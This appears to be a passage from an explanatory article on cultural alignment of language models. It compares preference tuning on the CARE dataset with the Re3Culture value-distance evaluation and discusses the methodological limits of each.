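| Training pairs | Subject | Who or what chose the better answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | Culture | Native speakers | +0.5 |
| CARE's questions with the model's own answers | Culture | A program | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback, translated | General | GPT-4 | +0.1 |
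| OpenOrca, translated | General | Nobody (GPT-4's answer always wins) | −0.2 |
| HelpSteer3 | General | Human annotators | −0.2 |

HelpSteer3 also has human ratings of answers originally written in Chinese, but it did not help, so the subject of the questions seems to matter a great deal. In the second row, a program using a translation model's scores replaced the native speakers. Across all three languages, this method achieved about 70% of CARE's average gain.

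The rest may be due to native speakers' choices or to the answers they chose from. The best-rated answers in CARE presumably came mostly from large models such as GPT-4o, so a small model could improve by imitating a better one. To separate these effects, researchers would need to have people from elsewhere choose between the same pairs of answers, then train a second copy of the model on their choices.

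The team also fine-tuned the models on CARE's human-written answers, without any comparisons. Scores fell in seven of the twelve cases, and Qwen's Chinese score dropped from 7.29 to 5.40. But this fine-tuning used a learning rate at least 14 times as high as the training on ratings, so it changed the models in much larger steps. The results therefore don't show that ratings are better local data than written answers.

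### Outside tests and foreign cultures

Models tuned on CARE also did better on two outside tests, BLEnD (short questions about everyday life) and INCLUDE (the collection of local exams), except on the Arabic part of INCLUDE. On broader general-knowledge exams, Llama's accuracy changed from 56.4% to 56.5% in Arabic and from 55.5% to 55.2% in Chinese. So the tuning did no apparent harm, but it probably did not teach Llama much either.

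In another experiment, Guo and colleagues trained Llama on questions about the local culture, questions about foreign cultures, or an equal mix of both, keeping the total number of questions the same. The mix produced the best answers about the local culture in both Chinese and Arabic.

According to the paper's introduction, mixing raised the Chinese score from 4.69 to 4.87 and the Arabic score from 2.98 to 3.50. But a later section attributes the same increases to adding local questions, and says that mixing raised scores further.

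If the later section is right, foreign questions alone raised Llama's Chinese score from 3.78 to 4.69, close to the 4.88 it reached with all of CARE. That would mean Llama mainly learned how to answer questions about culture in general. If the introduction is right, training only on questions about Arab culture lowered Llama's score on them from its initial 3.30. Neither version fits the idea that a model needs only more data about the culture concerned.

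### A test based on 700 people

In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) consulted many more people. Their dataset, Re3Culture, draws on over 700 participants from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, with more than 150 from each country. Recruiters checked each person's ties to the culture, such as nationality, language and length of residence, and looked for a range of ages, regions and ethnic groups.

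Participants filled in two questionnaires about their values. They then picked situations they considered realistic, important and distinctive in their culture, such as whether neighbours should press each other to set the air conditioning to 25°C in a heatwave. They ranked the values that mattered in each situation and wrote an answer, once giving their own view and once giving what they thought their community expected.

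These judgements were the test, not the training data. The researchers put the same questionnaires and similar situations to the models. For the main questionnaire, they calculated how strongly each person favoured each of ten values relative to that person's own average, then averaged the results by country. With *h*ⱼ as the human result for value *j* and *m*ⱼ as the model's, the distance is

distance = (1/10) Σ |*h*ⱼ − *m*ⱼ|

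If people put security 0.9 points above their average and the model puts it 0.4 above, that value contributes a difference of 0.5.

The researchers tested nine general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6, Grok 4.6, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, and five regional ones for Japan, South Korea and South-East Asia. They also fine-tuned 22 versions of Qwen3.5 27B, each on one existing dataset for one country.

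| Training data | What the model learned from | Examples per country |
|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | Most common survey answers | 222–258 |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Most common survey answers | 271–891 |
| CultureLLM | Survey questions reworded by a model | 980–1,000 |
| CulturePark | Discussions between models playing people from different cultures | 626–719 |
| CAReDiO | Questions and answers refined to be distinctive of a culture | 936–2,060 |
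| CARE | Answers that native speakers rated 8 or higher | 1,053–1,293 (China and Japan only) |

Yao and colleagues found that telling a model which culture or person to answer for brought its questionnaire answers closer to those of local people, whether the model was general-purpose, regional or fine-tuned. But a substantial gap remained for all three kinds. The instructions did not consistently help the general-purpose models on the concrete situations. Yao and colleagues do not name a best dataset, and they used CARE only as a source of good examples, so they did not test preference tuning.

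Their standard for a small gap was also strict, because they compared the models with random groups of participants whose answers were already part of the national average. A random half of the participants is automatically half as far from that average as from the other half, an advantage the models didn't have.

A more serious weakness of the questionnaires is that, in the paper's own results, a participant's answers correctly predicted which of two values they would put first in a concrete situation only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Distance on the questionnaire is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would handle a situation such as a family quarrel in Seoul.

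### Can two people speak for the Arab world?

CARE can be criticised for letting two students choose which answers counted as good for all Arabs. Guo and colleagues reply that their raters drew on online discussions as well as their own experience, and that additional raters agreed with them. But Arabic had only one additional rater. The team also made agreement more likely by leaving out controversial subjects, such as whether security concerns about the niqab are justified.

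That choice is reasonable for questions such as whether Chinese people like stinky tofu, since a good answer can say that some do and some don't. But it makes CARE much less useful for deciding whose side a model should take. CARE is also of little use to regional minorities, because only 101 of its 3,490 questions concern a region within a country, and only seven of those are in Arabic.

Native speakers don't always know the answer. They knew the answers to nearly all the questions about manners without looking them up, but Japanese speakers knew the answers to only 17% of the questions about specific things in Japanese culture. A foreign scholar of Japan might be a better judge of such questions.

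Re3Culture shows that it matters which local people are chosen, because groups within a country, such as the young and the old, differed almost as much as countries did (an average distance of 0.306, compared with 0.354). When models role-played local people, they matched adults under 45 better than older adults, and in Singapore they matched the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than smaller groups such as Eurasians. The models also tended to be closer to what participants said their community expected than to what the participants themselves believed.

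A larger panel makes these differences visible, but developers still have to decide how to handle them. Averaging the answers of young and old people could produce an answer that suits neither group, as with regions A and B. Yao and colleagues keep each person's answers separate, so a developer can at least see who disagrees. They do not claim that their panel matches the national populations, and it included only people with some knowledge of language models.

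### Higher ratings and less bias

People may prefer an answer for its clarity or usefulness rather than its cultural fit. Yao and colleagues examined 775 conversations about values and controversial subjects from PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries rated models' answers and explained their choices. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the person's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual content. Even when the two answers differed most in the values they expressed, only 10.4% mentioned values. People do not always state their real reasons, but a preference on its own is a poor measure of cultural fit.

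CARE partly avoids this problem because it asked raters to judge whether answers were culturally appropriate. Yao and colleagues go further by asking people which values lie behind their answers. Two participants in Singapore thought that neighbours should leave air conditioning to personal choice, but one put educating people with facts first, while the other put freedom to choose first. A model trained only on their conclusions could not learn this difference in values.

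Cultural bias is a difference in how well a model answers questions about different cultures, so better answers do not necessarily mean less bias. CARE's main test has no matching set of questions about American culture, so it cannot show whether the gap with the West narrowed. The gap between Chinese and Japanese culture grew for all four models. Llama's grew from 1.15 points to 1.77 because its answers improved in both languages, but more in Chinese, for which CARE had twice as many training questions.
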